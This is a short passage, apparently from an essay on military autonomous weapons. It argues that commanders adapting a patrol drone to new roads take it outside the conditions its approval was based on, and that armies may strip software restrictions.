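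Militaries also tend to use systems beyond their original bounds. American crews received the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense expects commanders to adapt autonomous systems in the same way. Trained people developed the new technique for the bomb and remained responsible for aiming it. The patrol drone has no such person on board, and a commander who sends it to a new road in wartime takes it outside the conditions for which the authority had evidence. Software can prevent the drone from flying there, but an army that needs the drone has a strong reason to remove that restriction.
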